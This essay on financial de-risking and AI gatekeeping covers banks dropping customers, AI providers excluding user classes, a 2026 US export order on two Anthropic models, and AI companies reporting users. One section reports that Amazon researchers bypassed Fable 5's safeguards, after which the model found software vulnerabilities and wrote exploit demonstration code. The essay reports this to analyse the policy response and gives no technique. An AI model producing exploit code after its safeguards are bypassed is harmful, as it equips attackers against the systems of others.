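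Banks took the FDIC's list as a warning, whether or not the agency intended it as one. FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg told Congress that the list had led banks to think they should end customer relationships, and he called this a failure by the agency, according to American Banker's *FDIC still facing heat despite efforts to calm Choke Point waters*. The FDIC withdrew the list. In August 2017 the Justice Department called Operation Choke Point a "misguided initiative" and promised not to discourage banks from serving lawful industries, according to National Mortgage News' *Choke Point is officially over, Justice Department says*.

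President Trump referred to the operation in the fair-banking order he signed on August 7, 2025. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, calls for banking decisions to rest on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". Trump told regulators to stop criticizing banks on the basis of reputation, and to look for banks that had turned people away because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

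Two of the regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, turned part of this into a rule that took effect on June 9, 2026. The rule bars them from criticizing a bank over risks to its reputation. It also bars them from encouraging a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer runs a lawful but politically unpopular business. They explain in the Federal Register (2026) that their past warnings about reputation had not helped predict which banks would fail.

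These measures do little for customers a bank drops because they cost too much to check. The order defines debanking by its political or religious motive, so a bank that drops 10,000 importers to save $2 million does not meet the definition.

### Where the money went

De-risking might be justified if it reduced crime, but none of these studies measured whether it did. They offer better evidence that honest customers found other ways to move their money. In the charity survey, 42% of organizations said they carried cash when they could not send money in time. Most countries that lost correspondent banks received more in remittances in 2018 than in 2012. Rice and von Peter think this may reflect a move to less regulated channels, though the money could also have passed through longer chains of banks.

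De-risking can make policing harder. GAO (2018) told Congress that channels other than banks are generally less transparent and more open to money laundering. In 2014, the British bank Standard Chartered told thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates that it would close their accounts within a month. Any payments they then moved into cash would have left investigators with fewer records. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, has warned that the retreat of correspondent banks could make laundering harder to track, according to South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*.

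Losing access to banks also hampers criminals. Cash is bulky and easy to steal, so a launderer who needs to move $10 million may find it a poor substitute. Dropping a class can also make sense when the bank defines it by suspicious behavior. Police on the Mexican border told GAO that banks had learned about "funnel accounts", which receive cash deposits in one region and are emptied in another soon afterwards. The banks then closed accounts that fitted the pattern. This is much closer to judging customers on evidence than dropping every firm that trades with Mexico, though an honest produce importer might still occasionally look like a launderer.

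### Dropping classes of AI users

An AI provider is de-risking when it refuses a broader group than the law requires because it does not want to tell the members apart. Refusing a group because the law bars it is just compliance. De-risking could happen in at least four ways.

| Class | What de-risking would look like | What judging individuals would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Blocking everyone in a country because some people there are under sanctions | Checking each user against the sanctions list |
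| Ownership | Refusing every company with a shareholder from a certain country | Finding out who controls the company and what it wants the model for |
| Small accounts | Refusing customers whose fees would not cover a review | Reviewing only those whose requests raise concerns |
| Field of research | Refusing all virologists because a few of their questions could help a bioterrorist | Verifying the laboratory and the project |

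Software can check a passport cheaply, so passport checks alone should not make a provider drop paying customers, though they could lead it to drop free ones. Reviewing a scientist's work costs more. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs two hours to confirm that a virologist has a real project and a suitable laboratory, the review costs $200. A provider that earns $50 from the virologist's subscription would rather not offer the service, but it would readily pay for the same review to keep a drug company's $1 million contract. Independent researchers and small laboratories would therefore be the most likely to lose access.

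Resellers are in a similar position to foreign banks that use correspondents. If a provider had to investigate every reseller's procedures, it might keep the few that bring in millions of dollars and drop the rest, along with all their customers.

Anthropic provided a clear case of exclusion by ownership in September 2025. Its terms already barred use from China and certain other places, but companies there were gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere. It therefore extended the ban to organizations that companies in those places control, wherever they operate, including any in which such companies directly or indirectly own more than 50%. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) does not mention a law that required this. It gives three main reasons:

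1. Authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people who work there want.
2. The companies could use Anthropic's models to build products that end up serving a hostile country's military or spies.
3. They could use distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of Anthropic's, and then compete with companies from the United States and its allies.

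The third reason also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. But the policy could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The article calls the policy the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers because of foreign ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI's products were already unavailable there.

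This is de-risking by the usual definition, since Anthropic excluded a class of companies without assessing each one. Anthropic argues that investigating them would not help, because even a company with good intentions could not refuse an order from its government. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* lists Chinese technology giants such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among those the policy could affect. These companies are large enough to pay for any investigation, so the cost of checks doesn't explain the exclusion.

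That is a reasonable argument for treating ownership as evidence of risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is the same for every company. A Chinese-owned hotel chain in Spain that uses a model to translate menus can give an intelligence service very little, while an AI laboratory could learn a lot from the model's answers. Anthropic could have barred only some uses, but it would then have had to trust customers' descriptions of their work, and distillation can look much like ordinary use.

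A 50% threshold also makes ownership look easier to measure than it is. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Dutch firm that owns 80% of a Singapore firm, multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 48% of the Singapore firm. But it still controls the Singapore firm through the Dutch one. Anthropic's broader wording about control would probably cover this case. A provider that looked only at the percentage would miss it, and a cautious one might refuse any company with a Chinese shareholder.

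As in banking, excluded customers can go elsewhere. The absence of American products such as ChatGPT encouraged Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, to develop their own models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic cannot monitor how people use those models. But excluding customers could still make Anthropic's models harder to distill, even if every excluded customer found a substitute for everyday work.

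When Anthropic excluded companies by ownership, its other customers kept access. But after the June 2026 order on foreign nationals, it suspended two models for everyone, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

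## The June 2026 order to exclude foreign nationals from two AI models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations it trusted to use the model for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

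Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier AI model. It was also the first large test of what happens when a government makes an AI provider exclude a class of people.

### From release to return

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Two law firms, HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026), say the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

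According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the shutdown happened because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Open to the public | Open to a few trusted partners |
| June 12 | Commerce orders Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals | Off for all users | Off for all users |
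| June 26 | Commerce exempts a list of organizations | Still off | Starts to return to the listed organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Still off | In use at a set of US organizations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | Open to the public again | Restored |

Some later accounts get these dates wrong. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) puts the second letter one week after the first instead of two. HSF Kramer places the release of Mythos 5 in April.

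In the letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A Canadian engineer at one of those organizations could use the model. Anthropic now only had to know which organization a user worked for, which it already knew from its contracts.

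### How dangerous was the model?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's account. He claimed that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks compared the result of the bypass to a working cyber weapon. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

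The government had good reason to take a bypass seriously. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had not reached those abilities. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models, and many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

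This is good evidence that the Amazon demonstration gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. A Chinese intelligence service could have got the same code from Kimi K2.7, which no American order can shut down. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in this result, but it reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

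The tests don't show how much further someone could have gone with the same bypass, since a weaker model that matches Fable 5 on an easy example may fall far behind on a hard one. Anthropic answers that its testers, who included the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the model was only three days old on June 12, and officials could reasonably wonder what further attempts would find.

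That worry applies to every advanced model, though. Anthropic had said at the launch that probably no provider could make a model impossible to trick, and it argued that a rule requiring withdrawal over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases. Commerce did not withdraw the other models that could do the same tasks. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts did not share its initial view of Fable 5.

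Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. A member of Congress asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

### How export law reached a chatbot

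A company usually checks a published list to find out whether its product needs an export licence. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the bureau can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, with immediate effect. The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that these letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments, and that this letter had no interagency review.

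Lutnick cited two powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce had never used it before, according to an export control expert quoted by Reuters. The second, a rule on military intelligence, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

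The second power fits the order badly because the order also covered Canadians, Japanese and all other foreign nationals. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern. Officials could reply that a Russian agent can pose as a Canadian, but that reasoning would also justify a worldwide ban on anything a spy might want, which would make the rule's list of countries pointless.

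The Act also sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and, if not, why the department thought it could skip it.

Even if both powers applied, Anthropic had to be exporting something. When a person in Berlin asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model stays on a server. For people inside the United States, the government relied on the rule on deemed exports. If a company in Ohio shows controlled blueprints to a visiting Brazilian engineer, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The rule exempts permanent residents as well as citizens, so a German living in the United States could lawfully have used Fable 5 with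 a green card but not with a work visa.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control.

| What the order controls | Who it reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Foreign staff who work with the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, as information needed to make or use controlled items | Foreign users who receive such answers | Lutnick's letter restricted the two models, without singling out any kind of answer |
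| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | The bureau had long held that remote use of software is not an export |

Only the last of these would support Commerce's order, and the bureau had issued opinions against it in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The same reasoning let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

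The essay also considers that the government might respond that letting people use a model may gradually give the technology away, because rivals can distill it. But the regulations already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreign national a finished program is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The comparison helps Anthropic but is not conclusive, since Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories distill its models.

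Commerce had another possible basis in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put some model weights on the control list. The Harvard essay treats that rule as rescinded, but the law firm Pillsbury points out that it is still legally in effect, although the government does not enforce it. The rule would not have helped much here, because it covers weights and does not cover people who only use a model.

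### The lawsuit and the bill

A court could have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. The company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to block its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

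Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether using a model remotely can count as an export, and the government could rely on the same theory again.

Congress had already considered the question for other technology. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' access over a network to items subject to US export law. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate received it the next day and sent it to its banking committee, and Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* recorded no further action by June.

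Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power. That inference is fair but limited, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Commerce's November rule on data centers avoids the issue by attaching its licence requirement to the chips, which have to be shipped.

### Was the shutdown over-compliance?

Anthropic denied access to many more people than the order named, including Americans, whom the order did not require it to exclude. This looks like over-compliance on a very large scale, but Anthropic had few other ways to obey on the evening of June 12.

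Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but that would have cut off an American in Paris and kept serving a French student in Boston. It could have asked users to state their nationality, but some would have lied, and export law would probably have treated Anthropic as knowing this. Checking millions of passports would have taken far longer than 90 minutes. Greenberg Traurig also points out that many requests come from software that Anthropic's business customers have built. An automated tool at an American bank might be passing on questions from an employee in Mumbai.

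On the first night, switching the models off for everyone was the only step sure to comply with the order. Legion took the same view. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" against Legion and obeyed under threat. Legion had a legal reason to say so, since it had to show that the government had caused its losses. Its account is still more convincing than the idea that Anthropic refused customers to save itself trouble, because Anthropic was keeping its newest product off the market while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it objected to the order the same evening.

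The later days are harder to judge, especially for Mythos 5. It had only a few partners, and Anthropic could have called each of them. American employers must record whether the people they hire are citizens, permanent residents or foreigners with permission to work, so some partners could probably have given Anthropic a list of staff allowed to use the model within a week or so. They would also have had to keep everyone else away from any tool connected to it.

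Anthropic could have checked passports and restored access to Fable 5 for verified Americans. At some point it changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an effort to comply. But it did not restore access for verified Americans before Commerce lifted the controls, and it did not explain why in its two posts. It may have expected a quick settlement or judged that the checks would take too long to build.

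Fear of penalties would also explain keeping the model off. Suppose officials fined a provider $300,000 for each foreign national it served by mistake. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in about $12 over 18 days, so serving them is worth the risk only if the chance that they are foreign is below 1 in 25,000. Suppose also that half of applicants are foreign and the passport check stops 99.9% of them. About 1 in 1,000 of those who pass would still be foreign, which is 25 times the break-even rate. A provider facing such fines would keep the model off even with such an accurate check. None of the published accounts of the letter mention a level of checking that would have protected Anthropic from punishment for honest mistakes.

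The administration may also have wanted the models shut down for everyone. If Sacks is right that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, the shutdown gave them what they had asked for, and the order relied on export controls because that was the legal power available. Export controls can restrict foreigners' access to a product, but they do not give Commerce a general power to take it away from Americans.

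### Short notice, missing data and the duty itself

Anthropic was short of both time and information, so the shutdown supports a narrower conclusion than critics of deputizing might draw from it. They might cite it as proof that providers will exclude too many people whenever governments make them police their users. The table compares what happened with what would probably have happened if one thing had been different.

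| Situation | Foreign nationals | Citizens and permanent residents |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Lose access | All lose access |
| The same order with 60 days' notice | Lose access | Most keep access if they show documents |
| The same 90 minutes, with every user's nationality already on file | Lose access | Most keep access, apart from errors and shared systems |
| An order to fix the bypass, with no rule on nationality | Keep access | Keep access |

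If Anthropic had been given 60 days, it could have built a system to check users' citizenship, and cutting off every user would then have been hard to defend. Some Americans would still have lost access, because about 9% of voting-age citizens cannot readily prove their citizenship. If Fable 5 had 10 million adult American users and they were typical in this respect, about 900,000 would have failed the check.

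If Anthropic had already had records of every user's nationality, it could have cut off most of the accounts the order covered that evening. But it would have had to collect passport details from hundreds of millions of people in advance, in case a government issued such an order. Users would have faced the harm, including the risk of data theft, every day for a benefit that came once, during an 18-day dispute. Even so, providers have more reason to collect this data after June 2026.

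Foreign nationals lose access in each of the first three rows. The restriction itself causes this loss, which would have been the same if government officials had checked the users themselves. The loss was probably very large, given how many people outside the United States use Anthropic's models, and neither better notice nor better data would have reduced it.

Gatekeeper liability itself therefore explains little of the damage. Fear of penalties may have kept Fable 5 unavailable to Americans in the second and third weeks, but the deadline and the missing data were enough to force the shutdown on June 12. The evidence from banks and from companies that receive copyright notices is a much better test of the theory of over-compliance, because those companies had time to decide and could tell their customers apart.

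The last row is closest to how the dispute ended. Anthropic trained a stricter safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, Commerce lifted the controls, and Anthropic made the model available worldwide again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed about access by foreign nationals. This outcome suggests that nationality was not the real problem. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy, and the order as written would not have prevented it.

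### Costs beyond the excluded users

The order also hampered people defending computer systems. Axios reported that losing the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies around the world. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Commerce exempted those employees only after two weeks.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and argue that such a ban locks most engineers at American AI laboratories out of their own best models. As evidence, they say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

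They also argue that the shutdown helped competitors. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, promoted its model as free from the risk of export controls. Z.ai must have trained its model well before June 12, so the order could have changed only the timing of its release and the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser show that rivals saw an opportunity, but they have no figures on how many customers left. A foreign hospital or bank that lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks would still have good reason to keep a second model ready.

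When Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, his letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic. The company had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to tell the government about malicious activity, which means passing on information about what its users do. Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented Legion, objects that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the licence requirement and offered no hearing or appeal.

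## Reporting users to the authorities

If an AI provider refuses to serve a user, they can try another, but if it reports them to the police, the police can act against them whichever model they use next. In Kraakman's terms, a company that reports a user is a whistleblower rather than a gatekeeper, because the report has no effect until officials act on it.

Reporting an innocent user also costs the company less than refusing one, because it loses only some staff time instead of what the user would have paid, as long as the user never finds out. The provider in the earlier example earned $50 from each user and faced a $10 million penalty for a misuse, so it refused anyone whose risk was above 5 in a million. If a report costs $5 to file and frees the provider from liability, the provider will report anyone whose risk is above 0.5 in a million. The pressure to report too many people should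 therefore be even stronger than the pressure to refuse too many.

### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) is the first formal analysis of how banks report money laundering. It shows how heavier fines can lead to more reports but fewer prosecutions.

In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives a usually correct but never certain signal that it is suspicious or innocent. The bank then decides whether to file a report. Officials see only whether the bank filed one, and choose how likely they are to investigate the transfer. If they prosecute a launderer whom the bank did not report, they fine the bank.

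Two other assumptions matter a great deal: that officials never fine a bank for reporting an honest customer, and that they cannot later establish what the bank knew at the time, so they cannot judge whether its decision was reasonable.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Then 180 transfers look suspicious, and half of them are laundering. If the bank reports those 180 and officials can investigate 100 transfers, they choose 90 of the reported ones and ten of the other 820, because otherwise they would never catch a bank that failed to report suspicious transfers. They find about 45 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, officials can't tell from the reports which ones look suspicious, and 100 investigations find only about ten launderers, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

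The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Among the 820 innocent-looking transfers, 1 in 82 is laundering, and officials investigate 1 in 82. If the bank doesn't report one of these transfers, the chance that it is fined is therefore 1 in 6,724. If a report costs the bank $100, it will start reporting innocent-looking transfers once the fine exceeds $672,400. In general, the bank will report them when the fine exceeds c/(βI), where c is the cost of a report, β is the chance that an innocent-looking transfer is laundering, and I is the chance that officials investigate it.

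The fine can also be too low to make the bank monitor transfers. If monitoring costs $20 per transfer, the fine must be at least about $35,000.

| Fine for missing a launderer | What the bank does | Launderers caught per 1,000 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Doesn't monitor or report | 10 |
| About $35,000 to $672,000 | Monitors, and reports the 180 suspicious transfers | 45 |
| Above $672,000 | Monitors, and reports everything | 10 |

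The last outcome is worse than the first, because the bank has paid for monitoring and reports that help nobody.

Takáts also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Officials investigate more harmful crimes more closely, which already makes it riskier for the bank to stay silent. If officials doubled their checks on unreported transfers in this example, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached about $336,000. Takáts suggested that the United States may have erred after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by raising fines while also investigating more.

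He proposed that governments reduce the fines, exempt banks with a good reporting record from fines for some period, or charge banks a fee for each report, since every extra report makes the others less useful. Governments could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that the charge would still discourage needless reports without costing banks more in total.

The fee matters most when reports are cheap. Suppose software cuts the bank's cost per report from $100 to $2, while monitoring still costs $20. Then no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor is also large enough to make it report everything. A fee of $1 per report would fix this. An AI provider that can generate reports automatically would be in the same position as this bank, although a government might struggle to justify to voters why it charges companies for reporting users to the police.

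The model overstates the problem in one respect, because a real report contains more than a yes or no. Banks describe what they saw, and investigators can rank reports by content or search them years later for a name. Even a flood of reports may therefore have some value.

### What happens to banks' reports

Takáts compared the model with US data. FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions were filing more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

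These trends fit the model, but they cover only a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer laundering cases after 2001. Takáts called the evidence scattered and offered the remedies as suggestions for debate.

Better evidence from Italy shows that more pressure on banks doesn't always make their reports worse. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks before and after inspections with banks that inspectors had not visited. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This doesn't refute Takáts, since penalties improve reporting in his model until they become excessive. Inspectors can also look at how a bank makes its decisions,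 while the fines in his model depend only on whether the bank missed a launderer.

US institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in the 2022 fiscal year and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators use the reports often, but mostly for cases they have already opened. About 71% of the criminal investigations the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2025 had a main subject linked to a suspicious activity report, but only about 10% began with one (11.7% began with some kind of bank filing, and suspicious activity reports accounted for 89.3% of those).

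Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute wants Congress to repeal the Bank Secrecy Act. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), he estimated from previous years that the IRS opened about 2,600 investigations in 2025, of which about 275 began with a report. He compared the 275 with all 28.7 million reports under the act, but most of those are routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000. If only the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports are counted, his estimate works out to about one investigation for every 17,500 reports.

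That figure is still too pessimistic, because it counts only one agency. The FBI linked 5,957 people it arrested in 2025 to bank reports, although FinCEN doesn't say how many of those cases began with a report. Reports were linked to 47.6% of the FBI's active investigations in its organized crime and drug program, and to 15.1% in its international terrorism program. These shares also include reports of cash transactions.

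So the reports serve more as an archive for police to search than as a way to alert them to new suspects. Anthony argues that if police mostly look up people they already suspect, they could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. That would protect innocent customers, but police can only seek a warrant for an account they know about, while a central archive can show them a suspect's accounts at other banks. The trade-off would be harsher for AI, because an archive of millions of suspicious conversations would contain much more of people's private lives than a list of payments.

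Nobody can properly calculate whether the reports are worth their cost. GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affect the outcome of cases, according to ABA Banking Journal. FinCEN therefore can't give banks comprehensive feedback on which reports were useful. Bank representatives told GAO (2024) that they could improve their reports with more tips on writing them and more updates on the most important threats.

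Simple rules would not solve this. Doubling the $5,000 threshold for suspicious transactions would have cut reports by only 21% in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO. Cash transaction reports already follow a simple rule, and GAO found that many go unused. Criminals also learn fixed rules quickly and get around them, for example by splitting a large deposit into several below $10,000. This is partly why the government left the word "suspicious" vague.

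### Reports of child sexual abuse

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC tries to work out where the offence happened and passes the report to police there. Since 2024, companies have also had to report child sex trafficking and adults who approach children online for sexual purposes.

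The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC staff marked more than 53,000 of them, or about 1 in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of the reports from companies contained too little information to show where the offence had happened.

Some of the least useful reports came from AI companies. Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in AI training data, and none of them identified an offender or victim for police to look for. NCMEC also named Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI among the companies whose reports mostly lacked a location. It noted considerable improvements at Amazon and xAI in early 2026. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's, but over 200,000 of these didn't explain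 how anyone had used AI.

The system does rescue children, even if its reports look like crying wolf. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, based on interviews with 66 people in technology companies, police forces and civil society, calls the CyberTipline "enormously valuable". Police told the researchers that their main difficulty was choosing between reports. Two reports might each describe a user who had uploaded a single image, with nothing to show that one would lead nowhere and the other would expose someone who was currently abusing a child.

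Between 5% and 7.6% of US reports lead to an arrest, according to estimates in the Stanford study that Techdirt quotes. That is far higher than the 1 in 17,500 suspicious activity reports that may start an IRS investigation, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the gap is that possessing the image is itself a crime, so a company that finds one has evidence of an offence, while a bank that sees an odd payment has to guess what lies behind it. Companies can also recognize known images automatically by comparing them with NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints.

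Better reports also help. NCMEC labels a report "informational" if it contains too little for police to act on or concerns a widely shared image that others have reported many times. Informational reports fell from about half of all reports in 2023 to 22% in 2024, according to NCMEC's *Briefly*, though higher quality explains only part of the drop.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Several reports can concern the same user, so fewer people were reported. OpenAI reports possible violence far less often. Its staff have to judge what a user means in those cases, because no image proves that someone is planning an attack.

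### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at a local school, before killing herself (Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

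After the killings, OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a police referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Seven families of victims sued the company in California. In September, 30 people who had been staff or students at the school also sued, bringing the total number of suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, accused OpenAI of causing the new suits by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

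OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days later, on September 21, British Columbia announced its own suit. The province alleges that OpenAI wrongly failed to notify the authorities about the user's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

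The plaintiffs will have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who were not its customers. The law doesn't usually require anyone to warn strangers about a third person, but California has an exception. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. People confide in chatbots as they do in therapists, but OpenAI had only an account and some text to judge from, without a therapist's training or knowledge of the patient.

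Even if OpenAI had a duty, it is unclear whether a report would have prevented the killings. Police would have received it about eight months earlier. They might have visited the family or taken away weapons, or they might have found no grounds to act. Whether the decision not to report was defensible also depends on how many other users OpenAI suspended for similar conversations who never hurt anyone. The decision is much harder to defend if there were five than if there were thousands, in which case Van Rootselaar's account may have stood out only in hindsight.

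The killings led to proposals in Canada for a law requiring AI companies to report such threats. Such a law would have to specify how likely and how imminent an attack must be before a company has to report it. A requirement limited to credible and imminent danger might not have covered this account, at least as OpenAI judged it, but if companies had to report any conversation about violence, they would have to report novelists, history students and people who say in anger that they could kill their boss.

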